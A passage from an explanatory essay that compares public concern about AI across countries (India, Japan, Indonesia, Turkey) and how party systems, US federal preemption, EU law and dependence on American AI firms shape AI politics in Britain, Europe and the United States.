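Only 19 per cent of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, but this doesn't show that Hindus are calm about it. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI, and a quarter didn't answer the question. Among those who answered, about 26 per cent were mainly concerned (19 ÷ 74). People in Japan were far less worried than Americans even though they had heard more about AI, so unfamiliarity can't explain that difference.

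Indonesia and Turkey both have large Muslim majorities, yet Indonesians were twice as likely as Turks to trust China and more than twice as likely to trust the United States (54 against 23 per cent). Foreign relations seem to explain this difference better than anything in Islam. The evidence on Buddhism is the weakest, because many Japanese and South Koreans have no religion and Pew didn't survey Thailand or Sri Lanka, where most people are Buddhist. To learn whether faith matters, researchers would have to compare more and less religious people within one of these countries, as Palm and colleagues did in the United States.

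### Which divisions depend on American institutions?

Spain and Germany have several parties and also have a left–right gap, so having only two big parties isn't what creates one. But a two-party system does force people who disagree about AI to share a party. Sanders has to persuade Democrats who welcome the industry, while Davey can campaign for a pause as leader of his own party. A British prime minister with a majority can also usually pass a law without help from opponents, whereas the Senate's 60-vote threshold makes alliances between left and right much more important in Washington.

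The fight over preemption can arise only where states can pass their own AI laws and the national legislature hasn't passed a general one. But the EU has already adopted a law that applies in all its member countries. European populists who distrust Brussels resemble the American populists who defended state laws against Washington. In both places, people seem to prefer the level of government their own side controls.

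The largest difference may be that the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. In the United States, AI companies finance election campaigns, and voters argue about the industry's power at home. Elsewhere the companies are mostly foreign suppliers, so people often argue about depending on them. Davey complained that Burnham's technology deal with Trump made Britain "more dependent on a Trump administration". The Hungarian essay expresses a similar fear about Californian software, although it has little else in common with Davey politically. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that Britain pool its efforts with other countries in the same position instead of trying to build everything alone.

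Dependence also helps to explain why British politicians propose treaties. If Parliament banned superintelligence, companies in California would carry on developing it. At the United Nations in September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for global AI standards, hours after Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", his term for AI in general (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). A Republican who wants America to regulate AI independently is proposing something that Congress could enforce against American companies. Britain has some similar influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has an American owner.
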